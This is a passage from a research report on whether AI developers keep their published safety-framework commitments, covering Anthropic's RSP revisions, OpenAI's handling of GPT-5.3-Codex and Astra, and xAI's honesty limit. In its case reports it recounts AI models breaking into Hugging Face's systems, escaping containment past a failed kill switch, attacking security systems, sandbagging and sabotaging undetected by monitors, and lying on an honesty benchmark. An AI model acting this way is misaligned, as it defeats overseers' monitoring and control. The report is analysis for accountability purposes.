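Anthropic's first RSP, for example, required a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024, Version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months, which weakened the policy. Anthropic announced the change and explained that the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. Version 2.0 also introduced internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. By then, Anthropic's latest round of tests had already been three days late under the old rule, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page.

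Direction is often the hardest of the five to code. Version 2.0 also replaced detailed lists of safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two levels Anthropic had defined, with a description of what the safeguards had to achieve. A developer may have to do more to achieve a result than to complete a list, but outsiders can check a list more easily. The assessor should record both effects.

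Change logs are a useful starting point, but they can't replace a full comparison. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In the change log for version 2.1, of March 2025, it wrote that it had dropped this promise, which it thought added needless complexity. On its web page for policy updates, Anthropic describes the same version as minor and mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards 52 days after version 2.1, at about the time the old promise would have come due.

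### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI adopted its framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and published a second version in April 2025. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lower tier for further research, and stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. The framework became weaker on persuasion, but OpenAI disclosed and explained the change.

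Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the change log didn't mention that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy with the update overall. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also warned that the change log was incomplete.

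The new rule is in a footnote. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below the "High" threshold, the result ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have risen significantly. This rule is weak because someone usually has to test a model to find out whether its capabilities have risen. OpenAI called its list "key changes", so leaving this rule out didn't break a promise. However, a similar omission could now be illegal under SB 53's rule on material changes.

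The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

### The rewrite that began in August 2026

"Critical" is the highest capability level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI promised that if a model reached it, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not do so in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*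 (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, still under the existing framework.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) attributes the rewrite to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the old framework dated from December 2023.

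OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the text of its framework. For its more capable models, it began requiring automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools. It estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also required stronger isolation from the internet for its riskier experiments. These changes strengthen its safeguards, but a company can withdraw a practice described in a blog post more easily than a provision of its framework. An assessor should therefore record such practices separately from framework provisions. The same applies to the practices described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November account of its safeguards from training to deployment.

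Existing rules stay in force when a developer announces a rewrite, so the April 2025 wording, including the promise to halt development, is the right standard for judging what OpenAI did with Astra that summer.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the third version of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and wrote more about models that might resist human control. An assessor would code both changes as stronger. But in the second version, from February 2025, Google had written that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition affects every other provision, so coding only the thresholds would overstate how much Google had promised.

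Meta's framework of February 2025 shows a limit of this method. Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", so it could relax them without changing the text. Comparing versions therefore reveals more weakening at companies that write precise promises.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet. The standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a very capable government. The new version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

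Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the change log, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reprints. The biological threat behind ASL-3 involves many people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model.

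Holden Karnofsky has since described confusion inside Anthropic about what the standard required. Some people believed it required protection against even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal in the time available. Anthropic did not mention feasibility in its change log. Feasibility and the stated reason may both have played a part, so an assessor should record the stated reason as Anthropic's own account, not as the established cause.

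### What version 3.0 removed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The executive summary of version 2.2 (2025) began by describing the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this language from version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones.

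In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compared the old and new provisions. The old policy would eventually have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by governments, a standard known as RAND Security Level 4. That standard now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. It kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

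In version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could automate much of AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors. In the second, all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Outsiders will usually know even less, so they could rarely show that Anthropic had broken these promises.

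Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it had not simply avoided the work, but the change removed an obligation that it might soon have had to meet.

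Anthropic announced version 3.0 prominently but did not list every change. In its change log, it describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post. Its updates page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, though a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been almost unreadable.

### What Anthropic added in exchange

Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, this report must assess the overall risk from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must examine a fuller version and comment publicly. Anthropic published its first report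 with version 3.0 of the RSP. A later report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report.

The other main addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, some with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, by comparing its automated system's results with those of its bounties.

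Anthropic says the Roadmap goals are not hard commitments, so missing one would not be a lapse, although failing to report the miss would be. Because the rewrite replaced promises with these goals, Anthropic's adherence rate could rise even if its conduct stayed the same.

A developer can also later weaken the commitments it added in exchange for relaxing others. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic was to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July 2026, it reduced the required audience to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Other staff still receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic had strengthened the policy in April, when it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Assessors need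 to keep coding changes after a major rewrite, because the rewrite's effect depends partly on whether later versions weaken or strengthen what it added.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic wrote a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under SB 53. It describes the RSP as voluntary and deals with legal requirements separately where they differ from the RSP. For example, the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while California's law defines the term with specific thresholds.

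This separation affects the adherence record because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If that framework is the compliance document, Anthropic can probably weaken the RSP without changing its legal duties, and breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP may carry no penalty. An assessor should record which document contains each commitment. Commitments found only in the RSP may reveal more about safety culture, since the company has less legal reason to keep them.

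### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic always meant the RSP to change. The proposal he developed with METR in 2023 suggested an escape clause to use if less careful developers pressed ahead, and Anthropic's policy had one from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency". In version 2.0, Anthropic extended it to apply whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

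Karnofsky mainly criticises the old policy for creating bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive security work or a pause, so the company had a reason to decide that it hadn't. He saw no plausible way to reach the next security level in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Staff could attempt long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The ASL-3 standard had been difficult but achievable, and he credits it with getting many teams to work together on defences against jailbreaks.

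Anthropic (2026) adds that it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Such definitions would have given the company a better adherence record than openly retreating from its commitments did, without making anyone safer.

Critics replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the conditions under which it would pause. Some said that people had based career decisions on that promise, or that Anthropic staff had told them it was binding. The critics argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can cancel the promise whenever it wants. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of important decisions that had depended on the promise.

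The old text supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its safeguards. It also supports the critics' complaint about emphasis, because Anthropic put the commitment in the first sentence of the summary and the escape clause in a footnote.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving their own views, at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. They still worry that Anthropic largely assesses itself and that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return.

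Their conclusion depends partly on their earlier view that Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause. If they are right, the revision kept a future broken promise off the company's record. Anthropic's honesty about the change counts in its favour, but outsiders will never learn whether it would have kept the old promise.

The expert reviewers for the AI Safety Index were harsher and accused companies of moving the goalposts. That charge fits Anthropic's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher well, because the company replaced it just as its models approached it. The charge is a weaker fit for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, since no model had yet triggered a pause.

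### When a revision counts as a lapse

Treating every weaker version as a lapse would punish companies for correcting mistakes and encourage them to write vague promises that never need revising. But if no revision ever counted, a developer could avoid every lapse by editing its framework the day before a promise came due. A three-part rule avoids both problems:

1. Assessors judge conduct by the text in force at the time, so a later revision doesn't erase a lapse.
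2. A revision is itself a lapse if it breaks a promise about how the developer will make changes. Anthropic, for instance, promises to publish each new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect.
3. Any other revision is not a lapse. Assessors flag it as last-minute if it weakened a commitment less than 90 days before that commitment would have applied, or after the developer had said it was struggling to rule out that it applied.

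The table applies the rule to nine changes.

| Change | Direction | Notice | Timing | Added in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | Weaker | Announced | After a round that was three days late | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards | The earlier lapse stands |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, March 2025 | Weaker | Listed | 52 days before ASL-3 safeguards began | A promise to reconsider thresholds at each upgrade | Last-minute revision |
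| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | Weaker | Listed | While in force | Other company policies | Revision |
| OpenAI stops requiring tests of fine-tuned models, April 2025 | Weaker | Unlisted | While in force | Nothing specific | Revision |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | Weaker | Listed | 8 days before the standard applied | Nothing | Last-minute revision |
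| Anthropic drops its general commitment to pause, February 2026 | Weaker | Announced | Before any model triggered it | Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Revision |
| Anthropic replaces the entry-level researcher threshold, February 2026 | Weaker | Part of an announced rewrite | Two weeks after it reported difficulty ruling the threshold out | Risk Reports | Last-minute revision |
| Anthropic limits who sees complete Risk Reports, July 2026 | Weaker | Listed | The month before the August report | Public disclosure of redactions | Revision, after a correction to the rule |
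| OpenAI begins rewriting its framework, August 2026 | Stronger in practice; text undecided | Announced | After evidence that Astra might be Critical | New monitoring and isolation | The old text still applies |

The July 2026 change exposes a flaw in the third part. A company that publishes a report every few months will often have one due within 90 days, so the rule would flag almost any change to how it handles its reports. The flag should therefore cover only commitments that depend on an event, such as a model crossing a threshold. The 90-day limit is also arbitrary. A 30-day limit would still flag the May 2025 change but not the March 2025 one.

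The rule doesn't settle the critics' main complaint, because it applies to what a company wrote in its policy, not to what people reasonably understood. If an executive publicly promised that Anthropic would never weaken its commitment to pause, that promise was a separate commitment, and the rewrite broke it. An assessor would need the statement's wording and date to record it as a broken commitment.

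Six of the nine changes are Anthropic's, partly because it revises its policy often and partly because it keeps old versions online and explains most of the differences between them. Counting weakened provisions would penalise companies that keep good records. Researchers comparing adherence with a measure of safety culture should score each company's record twice, once leaving out last-minute revisions and once counting them as lapses.

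## Case reports of commitments broken, disputed and kept

A case report tracks one commitment until it falls due and records what the company did and how it explained its actions. Scorecards and comparisons of framework texts mostly leave out the explanation, which matters for judging culture because a company can commit the same lapse by misreading its own policy or by ignoring it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

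OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for such models against misalignment, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

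OpenAI responded in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had recently realised its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

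According to the same card, OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. So if the framework did require the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI had not fully met the requirement. The remaining dispute is over how to read the framework and how autonomous the model was.

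Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI accepted that their reading was possible. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This argument is strong because a note in a system card does not amend the framework.

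The model's autonomy is harder to judge. OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests for autonomy, so it relied on proxies and on the opinion of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A finding in the system card also supports the critics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model for the government, saw it find new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Human experts took part in that testing, so it doesn't prove that the model could work alone for that long.

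OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied that rating because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests and the company could not rule the rating out. On autonomy, where its tests were weaker, OpenAI took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

This case is best coded as "disputed", but a researcher should also run the analysis with it coded as "broken", since OpenAI's reading depends on a condition that critics could not find in the text. The alleged lapse is narrow. OpenAI had done a good deal of work to prevent misuse by customers, and outside testers had spent more than 3,500 hours trying to get past its safeguards.

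### What the attorney general did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53. In February, his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face break-in in July. In late September he demanded documents from OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported that the state sued the company on 16 November.

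The suit by the California Attorney General's Office does not settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the July incident and similar ones, and its first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. It does accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and of failing to follow its own internal policies. A court has yet to decide these allegations.

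The complaint also blames the July incident on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state's lawyers infer this culture largely from OpenAI's conduct, so the passage can't serve as a separate measure of it.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made another allegation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published a second document in May, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The framework promised that OpenAI would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without mentioning tiers in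 any of their system cards.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. This answer is reasonable on cybersecurity, which OpenAI had rated for all these models under the older framework, but weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says it does not assess.

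The coding depends on whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If it promised to publish them, it broke the promise three times. Otherwise, it may have kept the promise by assigning them privately, which outsiders cannot check. "Disputed" is the safest coding until someone settles what it promised. Even if OpenAI broke the promise, the lapse may be weak evidence of how it weighs safety against speed, because printing four numbers in a system card would not have delayed a launch. Carelessness, or a legal department that wanted to say as little as possible, would explain it better.

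### xAI's deadline and its limit on lying

xAI's promises involved a date and a number, which leave less to argue about. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. It was to publish a revised version by May, but the fuller version came out in August, about three months late. Gallagher puts the delay at six months, counting from the Seoul deadline in February. Both figures are correct, because xAI had made one promise in Seoul and another in its draft. An assessor should code both as late but shouldn't treat them as independent lapses, since a single document would have satisfied both. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay.

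In the August framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. MASK establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time by Gallagher's account. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such a model, because it acts on a computer instead of only answering questions.

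xAI may have had a case for exempting coding models, but it needed to write the exemption into the framework before the release. Unless the August text contained one, the best coding is "broken". Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues, so an assessor should confirm the score in xAI's own model card before making the entry final.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying if, as Gallagher also writes, it falls just below the threshold. xAI kept its promise on that model, if only just. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three percentage points either way, so 49% is not clearly different from 51%. Chance cannot explain 71.9%. The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half the test cases and still pass.

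### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic's RSP required the company to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security around the model's weights and defences against people seeking help with weapons. Anthropic explained that it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule this out. It did rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, and left that model under the older standard.

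Anthropic called the step precautionary, but its policy required it, because doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. The case is best coded as "kept". It is also more informative than most, because keeping the promise took much work from many teams and the promise came due at the launch of a major model.

Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days earlier, so it kept an easier promise than the one in force at the start of the month. Outsiders can test the defences against misuse by trying to get past them, but they cannot inspect how well Anthropic protects the weights, so the public has to rely on the company's word for that part of the promise.

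### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, and to release such a model only once it had sufficiently minimised the risk. Astra was the first test of these promises. The table separates what the promises required from the additional steps OpenAI took in the summer of 2026.

| When | What OpenAI did | Whether its framework required it |
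|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment | No, because the rule on halting applies only to a Critical model |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Yes, if doubt is enough to trigger the rule; otherwise it acted early |
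| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones | Unclear, since the run was for future versions of Astra |
| Before release on 3 September | Isolated and monitored its work on Astra, encrypted saved copies of the model, and required alignment tests before internal use | Yes in substance, though OpenAI could choose the safeguards |
| At release | Monitored customers' use of Astra with tools, and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers | Not by name, but OpenAI relied on such measures to justify the release |

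The pause was partial. OpenAI said on 18 August that some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI can argue that the duty to halt had ended because it had specified its safeguards by then. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had listed isolated testing, restricted network access and monitoring on the day the company announced its doubts. "Kept" is therefore the best coding, although an assessor who thinks a list of planned measures is not enough could defend "kept in part".

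Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tied the slowdown to a broader promise, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That promise specifies no threshold or action, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it, and the company should not get credit for keeping it. The two-week pause is stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

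But the pause came just after a very public failure, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful whatever its culture. The pause was also short, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. The case therefore shows that the company would accept a delay of a few weeks, but not whether it would accept a delay of a year.

Whether the safeguards were good enough is a separate question. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

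OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI based the release on. Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining risk was "sufficiently minimized", because OpenAI made that judgement itself.

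On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed and that the company again paused training of its most powerful models. The August entry still counts as a kept promise because OpenAI had promised safeguards for Astra, not that no model would ever escape, but the incident shows that a kept promise can guarantee little. Astra's release also needs a second entry for the missing risk tiers, since a developer can keep some commitments in a launch while others remain in dispute.

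### A report published on time that fell short

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report within the six months that its RSP allows between reports. It concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out in the report.

This promise would count as kept on a checklist, but METR reviewed the report and judged in November that Anthropic had understated how much its research was accelerating. An underestimate matters because it makes the company appear further than it is from the RSP's threshold of a doubled pace of AI progress.

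METR's judgement doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone on purpose, because such acceleration is hard to measure and an honest estimate can be too low. An assessor should code the commitment to publish as kept and record the accuracy of the contents separately. If Anthropic turned out to have left out evidence it knew to be important, "kept in part" would be fairer. Entries should also stay open, because METR's judgement came three months after the report and a coding made in August would have missed the problem.

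### Which cases people record

The source of a case is closely related to its verdict:

| Case | Best coding | Who drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Disputed | The Midas Project |
| OpenAI's risk tiers | Disputed | The Midas Project |
| xAI's framework deadlines | Late | The Midas Project |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Broken | The Midas Project |
| Claude Opus 4 safeguards | Kept | Anthropic |
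| Astra safeguards | Kept | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's August report | Kept, with a fault in its contents | Anthropic, then METR |

One would expect this pattern from the way people collect cases. Gallagher explains that the Midas Project's public tracker follows changes to safety policies and violations of them. A watchdog has good reason to do this, but nobody has a comparable reason to list the promises that companies quietly keep. Reporters have little reason to write about a test that took place on schedule. Companies announce some of the promises they have kept, but they choose the ones that make them look good.

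Suppose two developers each have 100 commitments due. One keeps 90 and publishes detailed system cards, so a watchdog finds eight of its ten lapses. The other keeps 70 but publishes little, so the watchdog finds only six of its 30 lapses. A reader who counts reported lapses would wrongly conclude that the first developer is less reliable.

Real cases also depend on disclosure. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published the model's cyber rating and described its internal monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers may have had failures they did not disclose. Even OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company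 has since admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

The bias can also make companies look better. The news media missed nearly all the failed corporate climate targets that Jiang and colleagues counted. Dedicated watchdogs now make it less likely that such failures by AI developers will go unreported, at least for the few companies and policies they follow closely.

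A full list of commitments, with each one added on the day it is published, would avoid much of this problem, and case reports would still help researchers interpret difficult entries. A well-documented case can show that a company missed a deadline or exceeded its own limit, but not how often the company keeps its commitments. It can also disprove a sweeping claim, as OpenAI's pause disproves the claim that no leading developer would ever interrupt training for safety.

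A case also cannot isolate the effect of culture. In February 2026, OpenAI interpreted an unclear provision in a way that let it release a model without extra safeguards. In August, under the same framework, it paused work on a more capable model before confirming that the framework required it to. Its culture may have changed in those six months, or the July incident may have given the same people more reason to be cautious. The published cases fit both explanations, though staff surveys from before and after July could help distinguish them.

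## Insider accounts: executive decisions and workforce culture

A few executives decide when an AI developer releases a model, so a staff survey might have shown no change at OpenAI between February and August 2026. Suppose a company of 1,000 people asks everyone to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would give up for safety. If 995 employees average 4.5 and the five executives who approve launches average 2.5, the company's score is 4.49, which describes the workforce accurately but is of little use in predicting the next launch.

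If lapses come mostly from executives' choices, a survey could measure staff culture well and still fail to predict those lapses. Insider accounts are the main evidence on how often executives and staff disagree.

### Two levels of safety climate

Zohar and Luria measured company-wide priorities separately from those of the immediate team. They gave 3,952 production workers, in 401 groups at 36 factories, two sets of questions. One was about top management, such as whether it considers safety when setting production schedules. The other was about the worker's direct supervisor, such as whether he or she refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind. Over the next three months, an inspector audited hazards that top managers control, including noise, fire and toxic substances, and observers recorded how safely each group worked. The table gives the correlations.

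| Workers' ratings of | Audit of hazards that top managers control | Workers' safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Direct supervisor | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Ratings of top management tracked the hazards more closely than ratings of supervisors did, while the reverse was true for daily behaviour. The figure of 0.46 is imprecise because it comes from only 36 factories (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.69). Still, the pattern suggests that researchers should ask survey questions about whoever controls the outcome they are studying.

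Top managers seem to influence everyday work mostly through supervisors. Zohar and Luria cite two studies by Simard and Marchand in which supervisors' practices were the main predictor of workers' safety behaviour, and top managers' commitment added little. Zohar found in 2002 that supervisors with similar leadership styles could have groups with very different safety climates, depending on how much the supervisors' own bosses prioritised safety. These findings probably apply to the engineers who test AI models, but they apply less well to launch decisions, which executives make themselves.

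Teams can also be more careful than their company. Among groups whose safety climate differed sharply from their factory's, 84% scored higher than the factory, and Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate extra care as long as it doesn't cost too much. This figure calls for caution because workers on average rated supervisors lower than top managers (3.37 against 3.69 out of 5), and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. If the suggestion is right, an AI developer's safety teams would be free to keep inexpensive commitments, but executives would overrule them on expensive ones.

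### What each explanation predicts

If executives' priorities cause most lapses, the lapses should occur mainly in decisions that only executives make, such as whether to release a model before its safeguards are ready. The rate of lapses should also change soon after the company changes its leaders. If workforce habits cause most lapses, they should appear in routine work, for example as late tests and incomplete documents, and should differ between teams that report to the same executives.

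Testing these predictions requires sorting commitments by who controls them. The table does this for cases already described and for OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge. The middle column is an outside judgement, since companies divide decisions differently.

| Commitment | Who mostly controls it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development or holding back a model | Executives and the board | OpenAI's partial pause on Astra |
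| Giving a safety team computing power | Executives | OpenAI's 2023 pledge |
| Keeping or weakening a safety framework | Executives and the board, with advice from safety staff | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP |
| Releasing only models within a published limit | Executives, using test results from staff | xAI's limit on lying |
| Running tests on schedule | Testing teams | Anthropic's tests that were three days late |
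| Publishing a complete system card on time | Staff and lawyers, working to a launch date that executives set | Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card |
| Building defences against jailbreaks | Many engineering and product teams | Claude Opus 4's safeguards |

Late system cards are the hardest to attribute to either executive decisions or workforce culture, because the writers may have been slow or an executive may have brought the launch forward. An assessor with inside access could check whether the launch date moved after staff had planned their tests.

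The earlier model of adherence can include this division of control by weighting its two culture terms:

effect of culture = executives' share of control × leadership priority + staff's share × staff culture

The next table applies this to two invented developers, Tarrow and Belmere, with every other term set to zero. Executives have 90% of the control over a reserved decision and 20% over a routine one.

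| | Tarrow | Belmere |
|---|---|---|
| Staff culture | +2 | −1 |
| Leadership priority | −1 | +2 |
| Chance of keeping a reserved commitment | 33% | 85% |
| Chance of keeping a routine commitment | 80% | 40% |
| Average of the two | 57% | 62% |

The companies have similar averages but opposite problems. Someone relying on a survey of Tarrow's staff would predict its routine work fairly well but badly overestimate its record on launches.

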